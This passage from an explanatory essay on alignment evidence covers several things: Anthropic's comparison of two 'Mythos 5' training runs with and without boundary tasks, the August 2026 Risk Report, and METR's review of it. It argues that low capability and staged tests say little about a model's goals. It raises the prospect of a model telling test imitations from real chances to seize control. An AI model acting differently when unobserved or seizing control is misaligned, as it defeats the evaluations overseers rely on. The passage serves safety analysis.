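Both finished versions had learned from the same human text, so that text can't explain the difference between them. The result supports a targeting claim about keeping to boundaries, at least in simulated tests. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so its newer models probably didn't improve because they were trained to pass tests for it. Future improvement will be weaker evidence, because the company has now added similar scenarios to its standard tests.

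Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early boundary tasks and one without them but with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake. The targeting claim depends on people as well as on the optimizer, and here people had a method for teaching the intended behaviour but chose a model trained without it.

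### When low risk is not evidence of good goals

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. It cites the company's experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and the results of its alignment tests.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not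 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

A model that is unable to cause a catastrophe won't cause one whatever its goals are, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't change the odds that training gave it good goals. A favourable assessment doesn't change them either if the method would have given a favourable result whatever the model's goals were. The boundary-task experiment is better evidence about training because it compared two versions whose results could have been the same but differed.

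Limited capability is also a temporary reason for confidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied partly on it a year earlier, when the models were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. As models improve, they will have options that no earlier model had, which is a large change of environment even if nothing else changes. Developers can't safely test whether a model would decline a real opportunity to seize control. They can only stage imitations, and a good result supports the durability claim only to the extent that the model can't tell the imitation from a real opportunity.
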